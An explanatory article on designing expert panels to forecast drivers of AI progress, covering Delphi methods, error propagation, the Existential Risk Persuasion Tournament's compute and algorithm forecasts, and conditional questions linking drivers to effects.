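# Asking expert panels to forecast the drivers of technological change: question design and panel size

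## What driver forecasts are and why panels are asked for them

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what a machine or technique will be able to do, when it will arrive and how quickly people will adopt it. Many such forecasts rest on estimates of a few measurable inputs. For example, a planner deciding how much electricity to reserve for data centres needs to know how much computing power the largest AI training run will use in 2030. In a training run, a developer fits an AI model to a large body of data. The run's size is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations it involves, in FLOP (floating-point operations).

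The planner can find a starting point without asking anyone. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI development, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used in the largest language-model runs has grown 5× a year since 2020. If that rate continued for five years after Grok 4, the largest run in mid-2030 would use about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The ends of the institute's 90 percent interval for the growth rate, 4× and 6× a year, give about 5 × 10²⁹ and 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

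Published projections are lower. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extends a longer and slightly slower trend, 4–5× a year since 2010, to 10²⁹ FLOP. In an earlier study of physical bottlenecks, Epoch AI found runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by the end of the decade, while its *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the limit for efficient three-month runs on present technology at 2 × 10²⁸. A trend line shows where growth would lead if it continued, and a bottleneck study shows what would be physically possible. How much companies will choose to spend is a separate question, and Epoch AI expressly left a full analysis of it out of the earlier bottleneck study. A planner who wants one estimate that accounts for all of this might ask a panel of experts.

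### Drivers, effects and their units

A driver is a measurable input or condition that advances a technology. An effect is a result of a driver, such as a new capability, a cost reduction or a change in economic growth. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is a driver. The model's test score is an effect, and so is the electric power that the training run draws, which Epoch AI expects to reach 4–16 gigawatts for the largest runs by 2030. The same quantity can be a driver or an effect, depending on the question. For example, revenue from AI products is an effect of better models, but it also drives the next round of investment.

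In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name data, algorithms and compute as the key technical inputs to AI, with human expertise needed to combine them. Any forecast that reaches several years ahead should also cover two economic drivers: investment, which pays for the compute, and deployment, which is how much people use finished models.

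Compute is the easiest of these to count. Forecasters measure a single run in FLOP and a stock of hardware in equivalents of one well-known chip, Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Forecasters express growth as either a factor per year or orders of magnitude (OOM, or factors of ten) per year, so 5× a year is about 0.7 OOM a year.

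Data is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Epoch AI found that training sets for language models had grown 2.7× a year, and estimated the whole stock of public human-written text at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens. Investment is measured in dollars, but a forecaster must specify which spending they mean. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training a frontier model has been rising 3.5× a year, while total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

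Algorithmic progress and deployment are harder to measure. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, expressed as a factor or in OOM. Researchers can only infer it by comparing models. Prices are easier to observe. Epoch AI reports that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins can also lower that price, so it is at best a rough guide to algorithmic progress. Deployment can mean the share of firms or people who use a technology, the computing power used to serve them, or the amount they pay. Epoch AI put the revenue growth of leading AI developers at about 3× a year over the couple of years before its 2030 report.

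### Trends, models and markets

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) sorts forecasting methods into expert judgement, trend extrapolation, models, and scenarios and simulations. Extrapolation is the cheapest and has had some striking successes. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from 1995, when Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in their AI textbook, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Extrapolation works while the forces behind a trend persist, but the National Research Council warns that past data become a poorer guide if those forces change substantially. Extrapolating a driver has the same limit, because each driver has drivers of its own.

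A forecasting model breaks the quantity into parts. Epoch AI's bottleneck study based its electricity estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 chips and required about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. More efficient chips (4×), a more compact number format (2×) and longer runs (3×) would together cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI projected about 30 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity for AI in 2030. It guessed that the best-placed company would hold a third of this and might devote 80 percent of its share to a single run, which leaves 8 gigawatts. Neither fraction comes from a data series, so the model still relies on judgement, but it states that judgement explicitly enough for others to dispute.

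Markets are another source. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. To answer the planner's question, somebody would have to write a contract on the exact quantity, and enough traders would have to tie up money until 2030. Share prices are a rougher guide. Epoch AI inferred from hardware makers' valuations that investors expect AI to generate more than a trillion dollars a year, which bears on investment but doesn't give a figure in FLOP.

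### When judgement adds something

Expert judgement is most useful where the data series is short. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew roughly 6× in 2023 and about 2.5× a year from 2024. Chip performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. The slope of a line through so few years depends heavily on the starting year, and somebody who knows the product cycle may have good reasons to prefer one starting year to another.

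Experts may also foresee a break in the trend. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, by Epoch AI's estimate, and runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029. Training compute might then grow more slowly, unless developers make up the difference with more chips. Chip supply could cause a second break. Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI points out that once the top developers hold a much larger share of the total, their growth will depend more directly on world production. Extrapolation alone cannot show how companies will respond to either limit.

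Other quantities are unpublished. For example, outsiders have to estimate the training compute of many models, and for some models they cannot. Epoch AI's counts of models above a given compute threshold include only publicly announced models with a compute estimate. For thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10²³ FLOP, the total number of published models could easily be four times Epoch AI's projections. Employees of the companies that train the models may know more, but confidentiality can prevent them from using that knowledge in a survey.

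These are reasons to ask experts, but they don't show that experts forecast better than a trend line. The panel that Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted on how to forecast AI leaned towards statistical methods and saw judgement as a useful supplement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say that compute trends have real predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware. They also warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts (those whose outcome is known) to judge how well calibrated its methods are.

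### The five steps of a panel study

1. **Choose the quantity.** For the planner this could be the training compute of the largest run that any developer completes by the end of 2030.
2. **Write the question.** The wording fixes the unit, the date, the source that will settle the matter and the form of the answer, for instance a single number or a range with probabilities.
3. **Recruit the experts.** The National Research Council advises organisers to look at qualifications and bias, and at the balance of viewpoints across the group.
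4. **Collect and revise the answers.** In many designs the experts see a summary of the group's answers and may change their own.
5. **Combine the answers.** A common choice is the median, the middle answer when all of them stand in order of size.

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues followed this process, though it was about research priorities rather than the future value of a driver. The organisers wrote four open questions and invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part. They condensed the replies into lists of research questions and methods and sent these back for comment. In the second round, 12 of the 15 rated each item from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility, and the organisers averaged the ratings.

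The practice of returning a summary to the experts and asking again comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* recounts the first such study, which RAND completed in 1951. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers, given anonymously, ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360. RAND kept the report secret for ten years.

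The method was named Delphi, which Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, thought somewhat misleading because the procedure has little in common with an oracle. He listed its features as anonymous answers, controlled feedback between rounds and a statistical summary of the final answers. The spread of answers usually narrows over the rounds, mostly between the first and the second, as Dalkey reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968). Delphi became popular with technology forecasters after a 1964 RAND study in which Theodore Gordon and Helmer asked participants to name scientific breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years.

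### Consensus, replicability and accuracy

The bomb panel's final estimates fell within a fairly narrow range, but they have never been checked against an actual outcome. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the method's purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. "Reliable" could mean several things here, and each needs its own name.

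Consensus is a small spread between the experts' answers, and an organiser can measure it as soon as the answers are in. Replicability is the degree to which a second panel drawn in the same way would give the same result. Measuring it requires a second panel, or a pool of respondents large enough to divide. Accuracy is how close the forecast was to what happened, and the planner can't measure it until 2030.

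Dalkey used "reliability" only to mean replicability, which he likened to the reproducibility of an experiment. He measured it by drawing random pairs of groups from a pool of respondents and correlating the two groups' median answers across twenty questions. Sackman (1974) used the word more broadly in *Delphi Assessment*. After examining Delphi's sampling, test design and use of experts, he called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

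Consensus is somewhat related to accuracy. In Dalkey's experiments, 14 groups of students from the University of California, Los Angeles, answered about 350 questions whose answers could be found in an almanac, and the average error in the first round rose linearly with the spread of the answers. It is doubtful how far this applies to forecasts of AI drivers. The students were estimating existing facts and each drew on different general knowledge, whereas experts on training compute may well have read the same few public sources and may share any errors in them.

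Suppose seven experts answer the planner's question in powers of ten, where 30 stands for 10³⁰ FLOP: 29.9, 30.0, 30.1, 30.2, 30.2, 30.3 and 30.4. The median is 30.2, and all the answers lie within half an order of magnitude. A second panel of seven, recruited in the same way, answers 29.9, 30.1, 30.1, 30.2, 30.3, 30.3 and 30.4, also with a median of 30.2. Most of the fourteen experts have simply extended the 5× trend from Grok 4 to mid-2030.

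Now suppose that from mid-2027 the largest run can grow only 2.5× a year, the present growth rate of new chip capacity. After two years at 5× and three at 2.5×, it grows from 5 × 10²⁶ to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 29.3 on the experts' scale. Both medians are then eight times too high, and even the lowest of the fourteen answers is about four times too high. A third panel from the same pool would probably have made the same mistake, because nearly all the experts shared the assumption that caused it.

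## Asking for the driver's trend or for its effect

The planner in the earlier example wanted a figure for training compute itself. Others who commission panels care about drivers only for their effects. A finance ministry, for example, may want to know how likely AI is to speed up economic growth by 2050. It could ask experts how fast each driver will grow and use a model to derive the effect from their answers. Or it could ask the experts how likely the speed-up is and let them decide how to work it out.

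Asking forecasters for a driver's trend can give a very different result from asking for its effect. In a 2022 tournament, researchers asked the same groups for both. A model using the experts' driver forecasts produced a probability about four times as high as the one the experts stated. For the superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, the model's probability was fourteen times as high as their own.

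### Adding up the drivers

Models of this kind usually track effective compute, which is the compute that goes into an AI system adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms. For a single training run, it is the product of three factors:

*effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency*

Algorithmic efficiency is a ratio to some base year. If it stands at 10, developers need only a tenth of the compute they needed in the base year to reach the same performance. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so growth rates add up when a forecaster expresses them in OOM a year:

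*growth in effective compute = growth in spending + growth in FLOP per dollar + algorithmic progress*

Epoch AI's growth rates of 3.5× a year for training costs and 5× for training compute equal 0.54 and 0.70 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. The difference of 0.16 OOM is the implied annual gain in FLOP per dollar. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that algorithmic progress in computer vision had averaged about 0.4 OOM a year. If algorithms for frontier models improved at the same rate, effective compute would grow by 1.1 OOM, or about 13×, a year.

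Training compute already includes spending and FLOP per dollar, so an organiser who asks about all three and adds up the answers counts part of the growth twice.

The formula only gives growth. Deriving an effect also takes an estimate of how much effective compute the effect requires, and no data series can supply that estimate for an effect that has never happened.

### How errors combine

Suppose a panel's estimate of each of the three growth rates has a standard deviation, or typical error, of 0.1 OOM a year. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error of the sum is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.17 OOM a year. If all three errors have the same cause, they add up in full, to 0.3 OOM a year. Over ten years, independent errors would put the forecast of effective compute off by a factor of about 54, and shared errors by a factor of 1,000.

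The general formula covers the cases in between. For drivers with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ and correlations ρ between their errors, the variance of the sum is:

*σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂ + 2ρ₁₃σ₁σ₃ + 2ρ₂₃σ₂σ₃*

Shared errors are likely in AI. An investment boom that the panel fails to foresee would pay for larger training runs and for more research on chips and algorithms, so all three forecasts would be too low. Errors can also offset each other. Some teams in the 2022 tournament argued that cheaper compute would let developers spend less on each run. If so, a panel that underestimates the gain in FLOP per dollar will tend to overestimate spending. If those two errors have a correlation of −0.5 and the third is independent of both, the typical error of the sum falls to 0.14 OOM a year, or a factor of 26 over ten years.

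These factors all assume that the panel gets the long-run rate wrong, so the same error recurs every year. If the errors were the same size but unrelated from year to year, the independent case would end at a factor of about 3.5 rather than 54, because the errors would largely cancel out instead of accumulating.

Errors in forecasting growth also affect arrival dates unevenly. If an effect requires 6 OOM more effective compute than developers use today, it will arrive in ten years if growth is 0.6 OOM a year. It would arrive about three years sooner at 0.9 OOM a year, but ten years later at 0.3 OOM. Even if a panel is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate growth, the range of dates will extend much further after the central estimate than before it.

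### The driver questions in the XPT

The tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. One group had 80 members and the other 89, but published accounts disagree about which group was larger. The tournament had four stages, and participants discussed their forecasts in teams and wrote summaries of their arguments. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group substantially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

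Three of the questions concerned drivers of AI:

- How much will developers spend on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050?
- What will be the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of one GFLOPS (a billion operations per second) on a widely used processor by the same dates?
- By what factor will training efficiency on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, have improved over AlexNet, a model from 2012, by the end of 2024 and 2030?

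Participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for each date. Most of the 169 participants skipped these questions. Each question was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts, of whom only five to seven specialised in AI. The experts' figures below therefore come mostly from people in other fields.

In *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, Rose Hadshar and the institute converted the answers on spending and algorithmic progress into growth rates. They compared these with the default inputs of the Direct Approach, an interactive model that Epoch AI released in May 2023. The defaults extrapolate past trends and do not represent the overall views of Epoch AI's staff. The table below gives the rates from the comparison, with the spending rates converted to OOM and both drivers compounded over ten years.

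| | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts | Epoch AI defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending growth, percent a year | 6.4–11 | 5.7–19.5 | 34–91.4 |
| Spending growth, OOM a year | 0.03–0.05 | 0.02–0.08 | 0.13–0.28 |
| Spending after ten years | 1.9–2.8× | 1.7–5.9× | 19–660× |
| Algorithmic progress, OOM a year | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.21–0.65 |
| Algorithmic efficiency after ten years | 8–100× | 32–200× | 130–3,200,000× |

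At the midpoints of these ranges, the two drivers together would raise effective compute about 65-fold in ten years on the superforecasters' figures and about 260-fold on the experts'. On Epoch AI's figures, they would raise it about two-million-fold.

These ranges are not directly comparable, however. Epoch AI's are 80 percent intervals for a growth rate, but the XPT did not ask its participants for one. Hadshar inferred the lower rate from the growth between the group's median 5th percentiles for 2024 and 2050, and the upper rate from the growth between the median 95th percentiles. For the superforecasters' spending forecasts, the low path runs from $10 million in 2024 to about $50 million in 2050, and the high path from $70 million to about $1 billion. But a forecaster could reasonably expect low spending in 2024 and high spending in 2050. Growth from $10 million to $1 billion is 19 percent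 a year, well above the 11 percent at the top of the published range. The method therefore makes the forecasters look more certain about growth than they probably were. Even so, 19 percent is far below the 34 percent at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

The two sets of spending rates also describe different periods. The XPT figures average growth over 26 years, while Epoch AI's come from recent history. At 91.4 percent growth a year, a $60 million training run would cost $1.3 quadrillion after 26 years, more than ten times what the world economy now produces in a year. Growth would have to slow long before then, so the dates in the XPT question explain part of the difference. They can't explain all of it, because the superforecasters' median answers imply that the largest experiment in 2050 would cost only about $300 million. The forecasters also started from low figures. One team wrote that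 training costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for several years. If Epoch AI's estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4 in August 2022 is right, the superforecasters' median of $35 million for 2024 was too low on the day they submitted it.

For algorithmic progress, the choice of data probably explains much of the difference. The XPT question relied on an OpenAI series that ended in May 2019. Over the seven years it covered, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44, or about 0.23 OOM a year. The superforecasters' median forecast was equivalent to 0.19 OOM a year, about four-fifths of that pace. Epoch AI used Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis, which put past progress at 0.4 OOM a year but appeared in December 2022, after the tournament had closed. The superforecasters' forecast therefore looks very pessimistic next to Epoch AI's inputs, even though it was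 only modestly below the trend in the data they were given.

Hadshar's comparison gives Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress as 0.21–0.65 OOM in one table and 0.35–0.75 OOM in another. Its claim that neither XPT group's range overlaps with Epoch AI's is true for the second range, but the experts' range of 0.15–0.23 OOM slightly overlaps with the first.

### The forecasts as inputs to two models

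The Direct Approach estimates the probability that transformative AI (TAI) will arrive by a given year. It estimates the compute that TAI requires by extrapolating scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more training compute. It then uses inputs for spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate when developers will have that much. Hadshar replaced the inputs for current spending, spending growth and algorithmic progress with the XPT forecasts and kept the rest, including the compute requirement. The Direct Approach's output varies slightly between runs, so the figures below are averages of five. The last row shows the probabilities the same groups gave when the institute surveyed them at the end of the tournament.

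| | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts | Epoch AI defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival year | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |
| Probability by 2050 | 38% | 49% | 70% |
| Probability by 2070 | 53% | 65% | 76% |
| Probability by 2100 | 66% | 74% | 80% |
| Stated probability by 2070 | 3.75% | 16% | – |

Spending growth had the largest influence on the output, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Current spending hardly mattered, even though the superforecasters' $35 million is little more than half of Epoch AI's $60 million. That gap of 0.23 OOM enters the forecast only once, whereas the gap of about 0.45 OOM between the midpoints of the growth rates is added every year. Questions about growth rates are therefore more useful to an organiser with room for only a few questions than questions about current levels, which researchers can often look up or estimate anyway.

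One sentence in Hadshar's comparison gives the model's probabilities for 2070 as 35 percent for superforecasters and 46 percent for experts, but its tables give 53 and 65 percent. The tables are more likely to be right, because Hadshar got about 54 and 64 percent when rerunning the model with forecasts only from people who had completed the final survey. The 35 percent matches the superforecasters' result in a companion study of a different model, so it was probably copied from there. The source of the 46 percent is unclear.

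Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* is that companion study. It uses the model that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published in 2020. Cotra's model works much like the Direct Approach but gets the compute requirement from biology. It estimates that requirement from the total computation done during evolution or a human lifetime, the computing power of the brain and the amount of information in the genome. It then outputs the probability that developers can afford the compute for TAI by a given year.

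Hadshar reported the growth of each driver as a doubling or halving time. Converted to OOM a year, the central figures are:

| | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| FLOP per dollar | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Algorithmic progress | 0.09–0.15 | 0.19 |
| Sum | 0.33–0.39 | 0.30 |

The sums are fairly close because the superforecasters predicted faster algorithmic progress, which offsets most of the slower growth they predicted in spending and hardware. Yet with their forecasts as inputs, the probability that the compute is affordable by 2050 fell from about 46 to 20 percent, and the median arrival date moved from 2050 to around 2090.

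Part of the reason is the starting point. Cotra assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025 at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, whereas the superforecasters expected a $35 million run in 2024 at 7 × 10¹⁷. Cotra's run would therefore use about 16 times as much compute, a gap of between three and four years of growth at Cotra's rates. Current levels matter when forecasters disagree about them this much.

The model also does more than add up growth rates, such as capping spending on a single run at 1 percent of the largest economy's output. Spending growth again had the largest influence, while algorithmic progress had little. The XPT question was about image classification, a narrow task on which Cotra would expect faster progress than on the broad abilities that TAI needs. When Hadshar adjusted for this by making algorithmic progress 1.7 times slower, the output barely changed. The additive formula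 is useful for checking whether forecasts are plausible together, but it isn't a reliable way to tell which driver a particular model is most sensitive to.

In a 2022 update, Cotra raised her figure for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, more than five times what the superforecasters expected for 2024. Much of that gap came from the question. XPT participants forecast the retail price of a chip, while Cotra's update allowed for large companies paying only a half to a third of retail. One XPT team also reported that five of its eight forecasters had used outdated figures from a Wikipedia article the question cited.

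### Why the stated probabilities were so much lower

Replacing Epoch AI's inputs with the superforecasters' lowered the Direct Approach's probability for 2070 by 23 percentage points, from 76 to 53 percent. Using the experts' inputs instead lowered it by 11 points. Each group's own stated probability was 49 points lower than the one calculated from its inputs. Differences over the drivers that Hadshar replaced therefore account for less than half of each group's disagreement with Epoch AI's output.

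One possible explanation is that the forecasters were incoherent, and there is good evidence that some were. The final survey defined TAI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous annual high by more than 15 percent. Superforecasters gave this a median probability of 3.75 percent by 2070 and 3 percent by 2100. Experts gave it 16 percent by 2070 and 10 percent by 2100. An event can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070. If the same people answered both questions, some of them must have given the later date a lower probability, because otherwise the medians for 2100 would be at least as high as those for 2070.

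The experts were also inconsistent over time. During the main tournament, those who later completed the survey gave a median of 16.9 percent for such growth by 2100. In the survey they said 10 percent. That difference is less than a factor of two, so inconsistency on this scale can't explain the gap between the stated probabilities for 2070 and the model's, which is a factor of four for the experts and fourteen for the superforecasters.

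Differences in definition explain a little more of the gap. Economic growth of more than 15 percent a year is a high threshold, and AI might be able to do most human work without causing it. The survey also included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. Superforecasters gave this a 13 percent chance by 2070, and experts gave it 25 percent. If this definition is closer to what the model's compute threshold represents, the gap narrows from 49 to 40 points in both groups. As a ratio, the change is larger for the superforecasters, whose gap falls from a factor of fourteen to a factor of four.

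The remaining possibility is that the forecasters did not accept the model. Judging by their comments during the tournament, Hadshar thinks they were unlikely to agree with its assumptions. To calculate how much they would have to doubt it, suppose forecasters believe that the model is right with probability *w*, and that TAI won't arrive by 2070 if it is wrong. Their stated probability of TAI by 2070 should then be *w* times the model's output. For the superforecasters, *w* is 3.75/53, or 7 percent, and for the experts it is 16/65, or 25 percent. With the AGI answers, the figures are 25 and 38 percent. These are all upper limits, because any chance of TAI by 2070 if the model is wrong would lower *w*.

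The most plausible of the three explanations is that the forecasters rejected the model, but the evidence for this is indirect. The XPT had no questions on how much compute TAI would require, which is the assumption most open to dispute, or on whether TAI would follow once developers had enough compute. A question on each point would have shown where the forecasters disagreed with the model.

The comparison between the two groups supports the same conclusion. Their driver forecasts overlapped, and the model turned them into only modestly different probabilities, 53 and 65 percent. Yet the experts' own probability estimate was more than four times the superforecasters'. The groups disagreed mainly about the effects the drivers would have, so a panel that asked only about drivers would have missed most of their disagreement.

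### Experiments on splitting a quantity

Psychologists and forecasting researchers have tested whether people estimate a quantity better when they split it into parts. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group estimated quantities directly, while the other estimated their components, which the researchers then combined. Splitting the problem improved accuracy, especially on topics the participants knew little about.

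MacGregor and Armstrong found clearer limits to splitting a quantity into components in *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* (1994). They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting had helped on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, such as very large numbers in unfamiliar units, but not on six more ordinary ones. In their own experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates across ten problems. Splitting again helped when the value was extreme and uncertain, and otherwise often made the estimates worse. In a 2001 review, MacGregor advised forecasters to split a quantity only if they can estimate the components more accurately than the whole. He also warned that multiplying components is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

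Under the additive formula, even a small correlation between experts' errors on the components can cancel the benefit of asking about them separately. Suppose experts' typical error is 1 OOM when they estimate effective compute directly and 0.5 OOM when they estimate each of three components. If the component errors are independent, the combined estimate has a typical error of 0.87 OOM, a modest improvement. The improvement disappears once the correlation between the errors reaches about 0.17. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the combined estimate has a typical error of 1.5 OOM, which is worse than estimating effective compute directly.

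The training compute of the largest run in 2030 is an extreme number in an unfamiliar unit, so the experiments support splitting it into spending and FLOP per dollar. They give less support for splitting the probability of TAI, because a probability lies between 0 and 1 and one component, the compute requirement, is at least as hard to estimate as the probability itself. The experiments also share a limitation with Dalkey's. Participants estimated existing facts, so the trend behind a component could not change before the answer was known.

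### The case for asking about the effect

An expert asked directly for the probability of an effect can consider anything a model leaves out, which may be a lot. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is more ambitious than the Direct Approach and models the whole chain from drivers to the economy. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI take over more tasks, which raises output, and part of that output is reinvested. The model includes the costs of expanding production quickly and can allow for limits on energy. However, it leaves out the availability and quality of data, treats algorithmic progress as a single number and assumes a fixed set of tasks. An expert who thinks data will be the main constraint cannot express this through the model's inputs, but can state a lower probability when asked about the effect directly.

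Another difficulty is that a forecast of spending already contains a view about AI's effects, because companies will spend more if AI turns out to be profitable. Some XPT participants expected companies to limit their spending on training because they saw little profit in it. At the other extreme, one forecast allowed for almost unlimited spending in an economic explosion driven by AI. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' low growth rates into the Direct Approach, the model gave a better-than-even chance that AI transforms the economy by 2070. The result paired that chance with spending from a future in which AI disappoints, a combination few of the superforecasters would have recognised as their view.

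These are serious objections to reading the model's output as the panel's opinion, but they do not show that the panel's own probabilities are any better. An expert who gives 16 percent for TAI by 2070 has also relied on assumptions about compute, algorithms and the economy, but nobody else can inspect them. Two experts may agree on 10 percent for different reasons, one expecting slow growth in compute and the other expecting fast growth with little economic benefit. If compute then grows quickly, only the first needs to raise the estimate, but the organiser can't tell which expert that is.

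Driver forecasts are also much easier to check. Researchers could compare the XPT's spending forecast for 2024 with new estimates within a year of the tournament, but whether TAI arrives by 2070 may not be settled for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Nobody can yet score their 2070 forecasts, which differed by a factor of four.

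The finance ministry should probably ask for both the driver's trend and its effect, and keep the answers separate. It can check the driver forecasts within a few years, and the stated probability of the effect reflects considerations that no model covers. If the model's output and the stated probability are far apart, as in the XPT, the ministry should find out why before relying on either, and should not average them. It can start by asking the experts how much compute they think the effect requires. It can also ask for two spending forecasts, one assuming that AI becomes highly profitable and one assuming that it does not, so that each driver forecast is tied to a specific view of the effect.

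## Questions that connect drivers to effects

The XPT asked forecasters about the drivers of AI and about its effects, but not about how the effects depend on the drivers. Researchers had to connect the two afterwards, using models that the forecasters probably did not accept. An organiser can instead ask experts about the connection directly. Experts might give the probability of an effect for different values of a driver, estimate how much slower past progress would have been with less of some input, or judge what a test result implies for a real-world risk. Alternatively, the organiser can specify how the drivers lead to the effects and ask forecasters only about measurable indicators between them.

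### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks about one quantity on the assumption that another takes a stated value. Suppose the finance ministry wants the probability that AI speeds up economic growth by 2050. It calls this event U. As a driver event, C, it chooses the completion of a training run of at least 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2030. An expert's answers should then obey the law of total probability, in which the vertical bar means "given":

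*P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)*

Suppose the expert gives the high-compute branch a 40 percent chance and puts the probability of a speed-up at 20 percent in that branch and 5 percent in the low-compute branch. The overall probability of a speed-up is then 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5, or 11 percent.

Any three of the four numbers determine the fourth, so the ministry can ask for all four and use the formula to check that they are consistent. If the expert said 16 percent when asked directly about a speed-up, at least one of the four numbers would have to change. To keep the 16 percent and both branch estimates, the expert would have to raise the chance of high compute from 40 to 73 percent.

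The ministry can also work out how informative a driver question is before anyone knows the answer. If the large run happens, the expert's forecast rises by 9 points, from 11 to 20 percent. If it doesn't, the forecast falls by 6 points. Since the run has a 40 percent chance of happening, the average move is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 6, or 7.2 points. Now suppose another question asks about an algorithmic breakthrough that has only a 2 percent chance of happening but would raise the forecast from 11 to 50 percent. If the breakthrough doesn't happen, the forecast slips to 10.2 percent. The average move is 1.6 points, so the ministry should expect to learn much less from this question.

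Percentage points are a crude measure for small probabilities, because a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent counts for less than a rise from 50 to 52. A common alternative is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

Entropy is zero when the expert is certain and highest, at one bit, when the expert's forecast is 50 percent. The value of information is the average fall in entropy once the answer to the driver question is known. Dividing it by the original entropy gives the share of the expert's uncertainty that the question removes. In the example, the expert starts with an entropy of 0.50 bits. The compute question reduces this to an average of 0.46 bits, removing about 8 percent of the uncertainty. The breakthrough question removes about 3 percent.

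### Conditional trees

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used this measure to look for informative questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Conditional Trees*. A conditional tree is a diagram whose nodes are events that might happen on the way to a final outcome. Each branch shows how the probability of that outcome changes if the event happens or does not.

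The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They found the experts through their funders and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10 percent, so the group was not representative of the field. In an interview of about an hour, each person first estimated the risk. They then suggested events that were at least 10 percent likely by 2030 and would raise their estimate a lot. They chose the best one and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. The interviewer usually repeated this for two later dates, by default 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

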